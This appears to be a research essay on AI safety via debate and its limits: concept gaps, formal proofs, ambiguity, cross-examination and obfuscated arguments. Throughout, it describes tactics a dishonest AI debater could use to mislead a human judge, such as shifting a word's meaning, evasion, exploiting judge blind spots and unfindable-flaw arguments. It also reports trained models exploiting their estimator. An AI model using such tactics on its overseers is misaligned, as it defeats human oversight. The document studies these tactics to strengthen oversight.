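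The full argument is a tree of 31 claims, with one at the top and sixteen at the bottom, and the judge reads nine of them. If the range contained about a billion numbers (2³⁰), the tree would have more than two billion claims, and the judge would read 61. Each extra level roughly doubles the tree but adds only two claims to the judge's reading, so a judge can settle a question whose full argument is exponentially larger than the part they read.

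The judge has to rely on the honest debater to choose the right half each time. If the honest debater had disputed the correct count for 1 to 8, the dishonest debater would have won. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) compares debate to factored cognition, in which a person breaks a hard task into manageable pieces. In debate, the AI systems choose the pieces, and the judge looks at only one of them.

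### What the PSPACE result assumes

The general version of this argument comes from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory a computer needs to solve them. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a computer program H, whose running time grows only polynomially with the length of the question, for instance as its square or cube. They then compare what H can settle with different kinds of help:

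| Help | Problems the judge can settle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | P | Testing whether one number is prime |
| One adviser, who offers an answer | NP | Checking a completed sudoku |
| Two opposing debaters taking a polynomial number of turns | PSPACE | Deciding who wins a long board game with perfect play |

PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Complexity theorists think it is much larger than P or NP, although nobody has proved this. The first debater wins a question *q* if the following is true:

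> ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

In words, the first debater can make an opening statement and then answer whatever the opponent replies, round after round, so that H reads the exchange and decides in the first debater's favour. Similarly, White has a winning move in chess if White can answer everything Black might do next.

The result assumes that both debaters play perfectly, which no real system does. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) relaxes part of this assumption with protocols in which the honest debater wins even with limited computing time.

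More important here, the theorem assumes that the judge, H, always decides the last step correctly. It also lets us choose H to suit the problem, since it shows only that each problem in PSPACE has some suitable judge. With people, we have to use the judges we have. Later proofs about debate do include human judgements, but Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) point out in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that these proofs treat the judgements as defining what is correct. Such proofs can't show whether a person would understand the last step well enough to decide it correctly.

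Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy. They infer from it that, above some threshold of judging ability, the debaters' abilities are the only practical limit. They leave open whether people are above that threshold.

A judge's average accuracy is a poor guide to whether she understands the debaters' concepts well enough. Suppose a judge can correctly classify every number from 1 to 16 as prime or not, except 15, which she thinks is prime. She is right about 94 percent of the numbers, but a dishonest debater who knows her weakness will choose 15 every time he wants to pass off a number as prime. In general, a dishonest debater has a reason to steer the dispute towards whatever the judge is worst at checking.

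Irving and colleagues suggest taking a majority vote of several judges. If five judges are each wrong 20 percent of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong only about 6 percent of the time. But if all five learned at school that 15 is prime, the vote won't help. The honest debater can address the mistake by continuing the recursion and pointing out that 3 times 5 is 15. So a judge with a mistaken belief can still decide correctly if the debaters can break the dispute down to something the judge does know.

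### Checking a sentence with unknown words

Sometimes a judge can check a step without knowing what its words mean. *AI safety via debate* imagines a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics that the judge has never studied. Alice says that the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729, and Bob defends the lemma. They eventually narrow their disagreement to these four statements:

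1. The free functor from sets to groups is left adjoint to a forgetful functor.
2. There is only one such forgetful functor.
3. A functor has at most one left adjoint.
4. There is only one free functor from sets to groups.

Alice accepts the first three statements and denies the fourth. A judge who has never heard of a functor can still see that the fourth follows from the others, so Bob wins. Alice can't go back and deny the first statement, because she has already committed to the fourth as the first mistake.

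The judge here checks whether a conclusion follows from its premises. The judge can do this without knowing what a functor is, because "If these three are true, so is this one" uses only familiar logical words. The check works only if each technical term keeps the same meaning throughout, so an ambiguous term could hide a flaw.

Irving and colleagues note that, in theory, debate still works with a judge who can follow only three statements at a time out of a hundred. They expected readers to feel uneasy about this, and some evidence supports that unease. Zhang and colleagues describe 2020 experiments by Saunders and colleagues in which each judge saw just one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

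### Fortnite in 1800

In 2022 the AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn proposed a thought experiment in which the judge lacks nearly every relevant concept. A man travels back to 1800 and has to convince a random person that he played Fortnite, an online video game, before he left, while an opponent with the same modern knowledge argues against him. Hobbhahn thought the traveller would have to establish the existence of electricity, computers and the internet. He also thought a debate works well only if the judge and the debaters understand the world in broadly similar ways.

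Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, disagreed, and Hobbhahn revised his argument twice in response. He conceded several points:

- The judge doesn't have to understand electricity fully. It is enough to find the traveller's claim about it more plausible than the opponent's denial.
- The traveller isn't at a disadvantage just because his story has many parts. The opponent has to choose one part to attack and can't go back to the others, so the debate still follows a single path.
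- A judge above some threshold of ability could in principle come to understand any concept through debate.
- A simple falsehood has less of an advantage over a complicated truth than he had thought. The honest debater can begin by showing where the simple story fails, and introduce the complicated one gradually.

Hobbhahn still thought debate could run into practical trouble if an explanation took generations, and he remained less confident than Shah that judges would reach the most rational answer. They agreed that whether debate works depends on whether it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

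Plausibility seems an unreliable standard for the judge, though, because it depends on what the judge already knows, and a person in 1800 knows nothing that makes a video game likely. The traveller would do better to find a consequence that the judge can verify. For example, Alessandro Volta announced in 1800 that a stack of metal discs and damp cardboard produces an electric current, and someone who built the stack could feel the shock. But the opponent could accept this and instead deny that any machine will ever do a million sums in a second. Nobody in 1800 could test that claim, so a dishonest opponent should deny it.

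### The box that makes endless electricity

The pseudonymous writer bhauth put a similar objection to Shah. In bhauth's example, an inventor has a large box that supposedly produces electricity forever. Your boss believes the claim, and you have to debate the inventor in front of them. You say that perpetual motion machines are impossible, but your boss doesn't know the concept or the reasoning behind it. The inventor plugs in an appliance, which works, and your boss is impressed. If you ask for an example of anything that never runs down, the inventor can point to the sun.

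Some of Shah's answers don't need the concept of energy. One is that an appliance running for an hour shows that the box can make some electricity, not that it can do so forever. Another is that you should know how the inventor's trick works, because the debaters are supposed to be copies of the same AI system with the same information. If there is a battery under a false floor, you can tell your boss where to look.

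Shah also showed how the general claim could break down:

1. Energy can't be created or destroyed, only transformed.
2. Electricity is a form of energy.
3. The box has no infinite source of energy.
4. Together, these imply that the box can't produce infinite electricity.

The inventor has to reject at least one of these claims, and the debate then continues on only one rejected claim. If that claim is the conservation of energy, you could argue that people have tested the principle many times, that the confirming results outweigh the others, that scientists overwhelmingly accept it, that it has theoretical support, and that these together justify great confidence in it. Shah thought it quite plausible that the debate would soon reach something concrete, such as what happens in a particular experiment, which the boss could run.

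bhauth replied that the smaller claims still depend on the missing concept. Getting from a manageable number of experiments to a conclusion about every possible machine requires abstractions such as entropy and potential energy. Without them, the boss would have to consider each type of machine separately. What should you do if the boss asks what energy is and can't understand any answer? bhauth added that Shah's first claim isn't strictly correct, because of *E* = *mc*². We can repair it by counting mass as a form of energy, but then the boss has to learn that too.

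The objection is stronger against some of Shah's claims than others. The boss can check the fourth claim even if "energy" is a nonsense word, just as the judge could check the conclusion about functors. But deciding whether electricity is a form of energy requires applying the concept, unless the boss looks up the answer.

The argument for conservation of energy is harder still. In the prime-counting debate, the total was the sum of the counts for the two halves. A thousand experiments can't be added up to give a law of physics, because someone has to judge how strongly they support the law for machines that nobody has tested. *AI safety via debate* raises the same difficulty, noting that following one line of evidence works perfectly when considerations combine by something as simple as addition, but may not give the right result in general.

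Your boss could instead rely on the fact that physicists accept the principle. Shah recognised that a critic might want to rule this out, because a superhuman AI system could know things that no authority the judge trusts has accepted. He thought a larger debate would probably still work, but he found it harder to say what that debate would look like, because he didn't know in enough detail why physicists believe in conservation of energy.

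### Universality and the length of the debate

Shah's other defence was that a judge who can never understand the concepts is the wrong case to worry about. He thinks debate between arbitrarily capable systems depends on a universality assumption, which holds that a judge above some threshold of ability can settle any question if it is explained well enough and broken into small enough parts. Even if the assumption is false, he doesn't expect a gap in understanding between judge and debaters so large that unlimited time and explanation couldn't close it. He wants developers to keep the gaps small by proceeding in stages.

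bhauth thought that such gaps already exist between people, and suggested that one appears every 35 IQ points or so. Shah replied that people who argue with each other have far less time than he was assuming. They are also usually trying to make each other understand, which debate doesn't require.

By the end, Shah accepted that recursion would probably run into obfuscated arguments, which are so large that neither debater can find the flaw even if both know there is one. He also accepted that pointing out the trick fails if both debaters know from theory that the box can't work but neither can find the inventor's mistake. For that case he proposed debate cross-examination, to test whether the inventor gives the same answers in other contexts. bhauth conceded that debate protocols aren't totally useless. They still disagreed about whether the box dispute could reach claims that don't need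 the missing concept, and about how often gaps that large would occur.

One of Shah's defences is that the judge only has to verify a consequence, so it doesn't matter whether they could ever grasp the concept. The other is that the judge could grasp the concept after enough explanation, but this only helps if the explanation fits into the debate. A judge who would need a year to learn thermodynamics still has a concept gap in a debate that lasts an afternoon, even if the universality assumption is true.

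Recursion shortens an argument by leaving out the branches nobody disputes. It doesn't obviously shorten a radiologist's training, because the radiologist may not be able to break the skills learned there into smaller claims. Either the debaters find a consequence the patient can check, such as the width in three months, or the patient needs the same training.

### Proofs that a computer can check

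Mathematics is the best example of checking without understanding. Lean is a programming language in which people can write proofs that a computer can check step by step. Lean's kernel, which does the checking, only tests whether each step follows from earlier ones under fixed rules, so it can check a proof about prime numbers without understanding what they are for.

But someone still has to read the statement that Lean has checked. With Lean's natural numbers, for instance, 3 − 5 is 0, because these numbers don't go below zero. A flawless proof that *a* − *b* is 0 therefore shows only that *a* is no larger than *b*, though a reader might think it shows that they are equal. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), a Lean certificate moves our trust from the AI model to the kernel, but a person still has to decide whether the formal statement is the question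 that matters.

The AI model may also do the translating. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) describes AxiomProver, a system that translates researchers' problems from ordinary language into Lean and finds proofs. A separate program checks every step of a proof but can't detect a mistranslated problem. In August 2026, by contrast, people at OpenAI helped to formalise the proofs of ten results that a model had produced. They took responsibility for the proofs' correctness, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*.

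Some formal statements require more understanding from the reader than others. Someone who knows a little Lean can read a statement about sums of primes, but a statement about operator algebras depends on many layers of definitions, so the reader has to understand the concepts or trust others who have checked them. If the statement is right and Lean accepts the proof, nobody has to understand the concepts the proof uses along the way.

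### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. It had given the model about 4,000 problems. An independent advisory group of mathematicians had not endorsed the findings, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42 percent of the main results came with a Lean proof.

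OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, and revised 14 others. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and affected two related ones, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Infobae credits outside experts with finding the error, but Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the problems.

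Recursion should handle a sign error well. If someone points to the line with the wrong sign, a judge may be able to see the mistake without following the other pages. Finding that line is the hard part, and in a debate it would be the opponent's job.

But finding errors this way requires capable people or systems, and there was a lot to read. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist in London, looked at thirty of the manuscripts in his field. He thought seven were relevant, and only one of those had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Alex Townsend of Cornell said OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first.

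Other mathematicians complained that they couldn't understand the manuscripts. Melissa Lee's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026) describes a senior colleague who tried to read a solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have binned it. That is a serious fault in a paper, because other mathematicians can't build on ideas they can't follow. It matters less to a judge who only has to decide whether a result is true. If the paper had a Lean proof of the right statement, the judge could accept the result, even though the proof wouldn't help the colleague understand why it holds.

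Formal checking needn't take long once a proof exists. Mint reports that, according to OpenAI, its model took about 88 hours to produce its September solution to a famous problem about fluid motion, and another 17 hours to formalise and verify it. But the other results may not be as easy to formalise, since OpenAI may have chosen which ones to formalise partly by how easy they were.

### When narrowing doesn't settle it

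The dispute over Shinichi Mochizuki's work shows that experts can narrow a disagreement to one step and still not resolve it. In 2012 Mochizuki posted four long papers claiming to prove the abc conjecture, which concerns the prime factors of whole numbers that satisfy *a* + *b* = *c*. The papers introduced so many new concepts that few mathematicians could follow the argument.

In 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent a week in Kyoto discussing the proof with Mochizuki. They concluded that it fails at Corollary 3.12. Mochizuki replied that they had misunderstood his theory by treating some objects he keeps separate as identical. A journal published Mochizuki's papers in 2021, but this didn't settle the disagreement.

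Mochizuki's argument ran to hundreds of pages, yet the two sides agreed on where they disagreed, which is roughly what recursion is supposed to achieve. They still couldn't agree whether the disputed corollary follows, because they didn't agree on what the objects in it were. With nothing familiar to check, an outside judge would have had to understand Mochizuki's concepts or choose between the mathematicians on reputation.

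Formalising the proof in Lean could resolve this, but only if the attempt succeeded. The abc conjecture is short and stated in ordinary arithmetic, so if Lean accepted a complete proof of it, nobody would need to agree about Mochizuki's concepts. If someone got stuck formalising the proof at Corollary 3.12, Mochizuki could say that they had translated his definitions wrongly, and the dispute would continue.

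### Checks without an opponent

Zhang and colleagues ask when someone can reasonably accept an AI model's claim without knowing how the model works or being able to produce the argument themselves. They call this verifiability without transparency. In their setup, a person questions a single model, with no opposing debater, and checks selected details. The person accepts the claim once enough checks have passed and rejects it if any check fails or time runs out.

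The guarantee holds only if the claim is definitely true or false and stays the same throughout, and the person decides beforehand how much evidence is enough. Each application also needs an upper limit on how often a check would pass a false claim, however cleverly the model answers, and another on how often the person would carry out the check wrongly.

The first limit is often the difficult one. One of the paper's examples is a conference schedule that is claimed to have no conflicts. Suppose the schedule must meet 20 requirements and breaks exactly one. Checking one requirement at random has a 1 in 20 chance of exposing the conflict. Even a person who never makes mistakes would need 59 such checks to reduce the chance of missing it to below 5 percent, so it would be quicker to check all 20 requirements. In a debate, an opponent who knew about the conflict could point to it, and the judge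 would need only one check.

Random checks work much better when a false claim would fail many of them. Suppose a model is asked to multiply two large tables of numbers. Freivalds' check tests the answer by multiplying by a random list of zeros and ones instead of redoing the whole calculation. A wrong answer passes each check at most half the time, so it passes all five of five checks at most once in 32. Zhang and colleagues assume figures for how demanding each task is and find that five such checks can meet their error targets when doing the full multiplication with the same effort would not.

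More checks also make it more likely that a true claim will be rejected. Suppose, for illustration, that the model answers adequately 99 percent of the time and the person checks correctly 98 percent of the time. By the paper's formula, the chance of accepting a true claim is at least about 86 percent after five checks and 74 percent after ten. Zhang and colleagues' simulations used AI models in place of people, so they don't measure how reliable people would be. Answers that the checking model accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others.

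In all of these examples, the person checks a consequence in familiar terms, such as whether two talks are in the same room at the same time. The method helps much less when nobody can identify such a consequence. With the leaked police file, two debaters could settle what each precedent said and what the officer knew, and the judge could check all of it. But the judge would still have to decide which precedent the leak resembles more, which means applying the legal concept to this case.

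## Disputes over what unfamiliar words mean

A judge can check that a conclusion follows from its premises without understanding every word, but only if each word keeps the same meaning. A dishonest debater may therefore try to change what a word means partway through. OpenAI researchers encountered this in 2019, when they held debates before judges who didn't know the subject.

### OpenAI's physics debates

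In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe debates in which the debaters and the judge were all people. They wanted a way for people to get helpful answers from experts without being experts themselves. If a lay person pays a physicist according to how good the answers look, the physicist can get away with lazy or wrong ones. They expected an AI system with superhuman knowledge of physics to have the same incentive to make its answers look good.

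They tried hiding a text from the judge, which creates an information gap, but settled on puzzles from a book called *Thinking Physics*. One reason was that the puzzles need concepts that judges find unfamiliar and confusing. For example, an ice cube with a large air bubble in it is floating in water. When the ice melts, does the water level fall, stay the same or rise? (It stays the same, because the ice turns into as much water as it was pushing aside, and the air weighs almost nothing.)

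One debater defended the right answer honestly, and the other defended a clearly worse one. The researchers wanted judges to be right more than 90 percent of the time after at most ten minutes on a debate. They set the target this high because they wanted honesty to have a clear and systematic advantage, which a small improvement over some baseline wouldn't show. Their early debates weren't reliable, even with very smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour and could question the debaters. They don't report an accuracy rate, so we can't tell how far these debates fell short of the target.

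In the early debates, people could write whatever they liked, and the dishonest debater often avoided answering. In one, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice were denser in some places than in others. The dishonest debater understood the question but asked what it meant, then changed the subject by asking a new one. Judges found it hard to track which objections the debaters had answered.

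Sometimes the dishonest debater also set the framework for the question by breaking the problem down in a misleading way, then made claims that were each true but together suggested the wrong answer. The honest debater then had to spend the debate attacking this framework instead of explaining the right one. A physicist would probably have rejected the misleading framework at once, but the judge had no other way to think about the problem.

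The researchers responded with stricter rules. Each debater had to support their position with two to four claims totaling at most 250 characters, and could then object to the other's claims. If the other debater rejected an objection, that objection could become the subject of the next round, and the judge decided the debate based on the last round. These rules made it harder to change the subject. But 250 characters is about forty words, which is often too few to say exactly what an unfamiliar concept means.

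### The iceberg's displacement

One debate was about an iceberg floating in a tub, with an air bubble trapped in the ice. The dishonest debater argued that once the air escapes, the iceberg sits lower and its displacement (the volume of water it pushes aside) increases, so the tub overflows. The argument sounds reasonable, but "the iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice and the air inside it.

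Suppose the ice weighs 900 grams and has a 200 cm³ air bubble below the waterline. A floating object pushes aside its own weight of water, so the iceberg pushes aside 900 cm³ of water, 700 cm³ with ice and 200 cm³ with the bubble. When the air leaks out and water fills the hole, the ice still weighs 900 grams, so it sinks until 900 cm³ of ice is under water.

| Meaning of "the iceberg's displacement" | Before | After | Does it increase? | Would an increase make a full tub overflow? |
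|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume of ice under water | 700 cm³ | 900 cm³ | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Volume of ice and trapped air under water | 900 cm³ | 900 cm³ | No | Yes |

If the honest debater denies that the displacement increases, the dishonest debater can say they meant the ice. If the honest debater instead denies that an increase would make the tub overflow, the dishonest debater can say they meant the ice and the air. The argument has this general form:

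> X is true.
> If X is true, then Y is true.
> Therefore Y is true.

A dishonest debater argues that X is true and that X implies Y, but X has two meanings. Under the first, X is true but doesn't imply Y, and under the second, X implies Y but is false. Neither meaning makes both premises true, but the debater only has to defend one premise at a time.

The honest debater can try to explain the switch in meaning, but has only a few dozen words to tell the judge what the word meant earlier, what it means now and why the difference matters. Barnes and colleagues found that such explanations didn't work reliably. The judge also can't simply rule against anyone who is ambiguous, because honest debaters are ambiguous too.

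This is close to a vocabulary gap, since most people can understand both meanings once someone explains them. The judge doesn't realise that the word has two meanings, as with "malice" in libel law. Barnes and colleagues expected more complex concepts to cause much more trouble, because debaters might not have room to rule out every wrong interpretation.

### Questioning an earlier copy

Barnes and colleagues' solution was debate cross-examination, which relies on the fact that people can copy an AI system. With the iceberg, it would work like this:

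1. The dishonest debater makes the argument, and the people running the debate save a copy of that debater as it was at that moment.
2. The honest debater asks the copy whether "the iceberg's displacement" includes the air.
3. The copy answers without knowing which premise the honest debater will attack.
4. If the copy says that it means only the ice, the honest debater attacks the step from more displacement to overflowing. If the copy says that it includes the air, the honest debater attacks the claim that the displacement increases.
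5. If the dishonest debater later switches to the other meaning, the honest debater shows the judge what the copy said.

The switch only works if the dishonest debater knows which premise is under attack, and the copy doesn't know this. In the Bible, Daniel uses a similar method when two elders claim to have seen Susanna with a lover under a tree. He questions them separately, and they name different kinds of tree. Listeners don't need to know anything about trees to see that the elders are lying. Similarly, a judge who is unsure what displacement is can still see that "it includes the air" contradicts "it doesn't include the air".

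The questioning happens outside the main debate, so the judge reads only the answers that a debater chooses to quote. Since nobody can copy a person, the human debaters approximated the rule. If an answer surprised the questioner, they replayed the debate from the point where the word first came up. This required some good faith, because a debater who was losing could keep asking to go back. Barnes and colleagues thought cross-examination looked promising in several practical examples, but they didn't measure how much it improved judges' accuracy.

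### From PSPACE to NEXP

Barnes and colleagues also claim that cross-examination raises the theoretical limit of debate from PSPACE to NEXP. Without it, the judge must be able to read everything that matters. A computer with enough memory for one transcript could then determine who should win by trying every possible debate, so debate can't settle anything outside PSPACE. NEXP contains problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that may be exponentially long. It includes all of PSPACE and is probably much larger, though nobody has proved this.

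A dishonest debater might claim to have solved a crossword that has no solution and has more squares than there are atoms in the Earth. The judge could never read the completed grid, and any summary short enough to read would fit a vast number of different grids. But the honest debater can ask one copy of the dishonest debater for an across answer and another copy for a down answer that crosses it. If all the copies have the same grid in mind, it must contain a wrong answer, and the honest debater can ask about that one. If they have different grids in mind, they will eventually give different letters for the same square.

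This works only if the honest debater knows where the mistake is in a grid of that size and what each copy is likely to answer. The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, which gives them this knowledge.

### Evasive answers

A dishonest debater might avoid contradicting itself by never saying anything definite. If asked whether the displacement includes the air, the copy could reply that this is the wrong way to look at it. Barnes and colleagues hoped that the honest debater could rephrase the question and show the judge that the opponent was evading it. A debater who won't say whether a claim is true also shouldn't be able to rely on it later. But the judge must recognise the evasion, and sometimes a question really is the wrong way to look at a problem. Barnes and colleagues thought that some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat cross-examination.

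Honest debaters could also contradict themselves. One reader of the forum post worried about questions so hard to understand that two honest people would answer them differently. The rules make this worse by letting a debater ask the same question roughly ten times and choose which answer to show the judge. An honest debater who misunderstands a question 5 percent of the time has a 40 percent chance of giving at least one bad answer in ten.

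It's also unclear how AI systems would learn to play this game. A dishonest debater benefits from agreeing with its own copies while being unpredictable to its opponent, which is a copy of the same system. Barnes and colleagues compared this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of identical players, in which teammates lose unless they choose the same move. They suspected that the game has no equilibrium, which could make training unstable.

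### How courts fix meanings

Cross-examination in court has a different main purpose. DeBenedetto and Peruzzi (2026) argue that it aims at higher-order defeat, or giving people a reason to distrust the testimony, such as by showing that an eyewitness wasn't wearing their glasses. Witnesses also remember earlier questions and can adjust their answers. A deposition is a little closer to debate cross-examination, because a lawyer can use it to contradict what the witness says later at trial.

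Courts mostly settle what words mean in other ways. Many statutes define their own terms, and legislators usually wrote the definition long before the dispute, so neither side could choose it to suit its case. If a statute doesn't define a term, a precedent may, as *Liparota* did for "knowingly" in the food stamp law. The two sides can also stipulate facts, which means they agree on them so that neither has to prove them.

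Stipulated facts are the easiest of these for a debate to copy. Cross-examination lets the debaters find out in advance which claims they both accept, and Barnes and colleagues told judges to treat those claims as true. But if both debaters accept a wrong definition of displacement, a judge who doesn't know physics can't correct it, whereas a judge who knows the law can correct a legal mistake that both lawyers make.

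A debate can also have something like statutory definitions. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano added a "question-definer", a person who answered the debaters' questions about the wording of the puzzle but didn't see the debate. This stopped the debaters from arguing about what the puzzle meant. But the question-definer was supposed to know no more physics than the judge, so they couldn't define the concepts that the debaters introduced.

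Precedent is much harder to copy. The people running debates could keep a record of earlier rulings on what "displacement" means and make later judges follow them. This would help when the same question came up again, but someone would have to decide whether a new debate was similar enough to the earlier one. That can take a lot of knowledge, as with the leaked police file. A confused judge's ruling would also mislead later judges.

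### Obfuscated arguments

Even when every word is clear, an argument may contain a mistake that neither debater can find. Elizabeth Barnes discovered this while playing both sides of a debate about two pipes that squirt water. She was confident that, without friction, both had to squirt equally far, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But under Bernoulli's principle, pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, which seemed to imply that one pipe had higher pressure and would squirt further. She was fairly sure this argument was wrong but couldn't find the flaw, even though she had written it herself.

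Arguments like this are surprisingly easy to construct. Suppose a debater wants to prove that 9 is prime, and there is a coin under a cup that nobody can lift. The debater makes two claims:

1. The coin shows heads.
2. If the coin shows heads, then 9 is prime.

The first claim is "If the coin shows tails, 9 is prime," and the second is "If the coin shows heads, 9 is prime." If both are true, 9 is prime. Logicians count an "if" statement as false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. Since 9 is not prime, the first claim is false if the coin shows tails, and the second is false if it shows heads. Both debaters know that exactly one claim is false, but neither knows which.

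The dishonest debater can then defend each claim in a similar way with another hidden coin, which produces four claims, one of them false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and only one is false. An honest debater who has to guess which half to challenge each time has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching the false claim. In a real debate, the dishonest debater would replace the coins with relevant claims that seem about as likely to be true as false.

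Cross-examination doesn't help, because "the coin shows heads" isn't ambiguous. The copies can all give the same answer, and the dishonest debater isn't hiding where the mistake is, because they don't know either.

The judge can't safely reject every long argument in which each step matters, because honest arguments often take this form too. Barnes and Christiano wrote partial honest arguments for two of the physics puzzles. Each already had about 30 claims when less than half of it was written. To side with the honest debater on a single claim, the judge would often have needed to be at least 99 percent confident about it.

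This problem can arise from a concept gap, where an expert reaches the answer quickly using concepts that the judge doesn't have. To persuade the judge, the expert then needs a much longer argument in simpler terms, and may be no better than anyone else at finding mistakes in it. The expert might also sense from experience that the opponent's approach is suspicious but be unable to justify this to a lay person, much as a courtroom judge may sense that a legal claim will fail without being able to explain why.

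Obfuscated arguments also remove most of the theoretical gain from cross-examination. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters have realistic computing power, debate can only settle problems in a class called MA. For these problems, a single adviser could write a proof of manageable length that the judge could check, perhaps with some random tests. Adding an opponent therefore doesn't expand the range of problems the judge can settle.

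Barnes and Christiano thought they could construct obfuscated arguments for every physics question they had studied. But they hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws, so some of the arguments may have been easier to refute than they seemed.

### Prover-estimator debate

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* avoids obfuscated arguments by having the debaters write out the full argument, which loses the efficiency of recursion. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, keep recursion but no longer require the honest side to find the mistake. They call the debaters Alice, the prover, and Bob, the estimator:

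1. Alice breaks her claim down into smaller claims.
2. Bob estimates the probability that each is true. His estimates can depend on whether the earlier claims in the list are true.
3. Alice picks one claim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right.
4. They repeat this with the claim she picked. Alice scores points if Bob's new estimates are inconsistent with his old one in the direction she predicted, and loses points if they are inconsistent in the other direction.
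5. In the last round, the judge decides whether the remaining claim is true, and Alice scores according to how far Bob's estimate was from the truth.

Suppose Alice's argument has ten claims, one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob can say that each claim is 90 percent likely to be true but that they aren't all true. Alice now has to find a mistake in his estimates. If she picks a claim and says that 90 percent is too low, she gains 0.1 points the nine times in ten that the claim is true and loses 0.9 points the one time it is false. Her average gain is zero, so hiding a mistake that she can't find herself doesn't help her.

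Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, whatever Alice does, Bob can produce estimates that, on average across the questions, she can't tell from the truth. He needs only somewhat more computing power than Alice, as long as she doesn't split each claim into too many parts.

The main limitation is that an honest Alice needs a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of its parts. More precisely, if each of those probabilities changes by less than ε, the probability of the conclusion must change by less than ρε, where ρ is below 1. A proof that needs all ten of its steps isn't stable, because if each step becomes 99 percent likely instead of certain, the probability of the conclusion falls to about 90 percent. If an argument needs only most of its evidence to be right, the probability of its conclusion would hardly change.

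If an honest argument is unstable, Alice may fail to win with the right answer, but Bob can still defeat a wrong one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore say that stability is needed for usefulness rather than safety. But they suggest making arguments stable by using many independent pieces of evidence. Safety then does depend on whether the evidence is really independent, which the protocol doesn't check.

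*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) gave a simpler account of the protocol on a forum. Barnes replied that she was impressed by the technical work but didn't think it solved her original examples, because it excludes arguments in which errors accumulate. In the same discussion, Irving said that Bob has to know what Alice knows. If Alice is a stronger system, she may be able to use arguments that Bob can't handle.

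The protocol, which is meant to deal with hidden mistakes, also drops counterarguments. That removes cross-examination, the device designed to deal with shifting meanings. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, lists as an open problem how to bring counterarguments back without losing the protection against obfuscated arguments.

An early attempt to train AI systems this way went badly. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained two copies of a one-billion-parameter language model on questions about long passages. The models learned to exploit weaknesses in the estimator or stopped producing useful arguments. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the theory and how the models learn, and don't think size alone explains it. This is a reason for caution, but results from such a small model are weak evidence of what a much more capable one would do.

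### Arguments that one mistake can overturn

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* handles the same class of problems with simpler rules. Alice breaks her claim into parts and says which are true. Bob can then show that the argument is too sensitive to mistakes, in which case Alice loses, or pick one part to debate further.

Suppose Alice and Bob agree that a statistical assumption is justified if most of 99 published papers are correct and support it. Alice claims that 66 papers meet both conditions. If the assumption isn't justified, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 claims are false. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random and have about a 1 in 4 chance of finding a false one, even if he knows nothing about the papers. But if Alice claims that exactly 50 papers meet both conditions, a single mistake could overturn her conclusion, and Bob wins by pointing this out.

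The paper measures this with a number called fractional block sensitivity, which I will write as ρ here, following the paper's notation.

 (It is a different quantity from the ρ in the definition of stability.) It is 4 for a majority vote in which Alice claims two-thirds of the votes, and 99 for a proof that needs all 99 of its steps. Bob has at least a 1 in ρ chance of picking a false claim in each round, so over *d* rounds he catches a wrong answer with probability at least:

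> 1 / ρᵈ

With three rounds and ρ = 4, this is 1 in 64. If they repeat the debate 191 times, Bob has at least a 95 percent chance of catching a wrong answer at least once. Checking every claim at the bottom would take 99 × 99 × 99, or 970,299, judgements.

Under this protocol, honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, and this guarantee covers every individual question, whereas prover-estimator debate only guarantees good results on average. The paper also proves that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box, meaning that it can obtain the judge's verdicts but can't use any knowledge of how the judge reaches them.

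### What both protocols leave to the judge

Neither protocol closes a concept gap, because both, like the original proposal, rely on the judge to answer the last question correctly. In a forum post about systematic human error, Irving explains that debate theory starts from a procedure that would give a safe answer if people carried out every step. Debate only saves them from carrying out most of the steps. If people would get the wrong answer even with unlimited time, debate may just reach it faster. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* accordingly lists good human input and a solution to obfuscated arguments as separate requirements.

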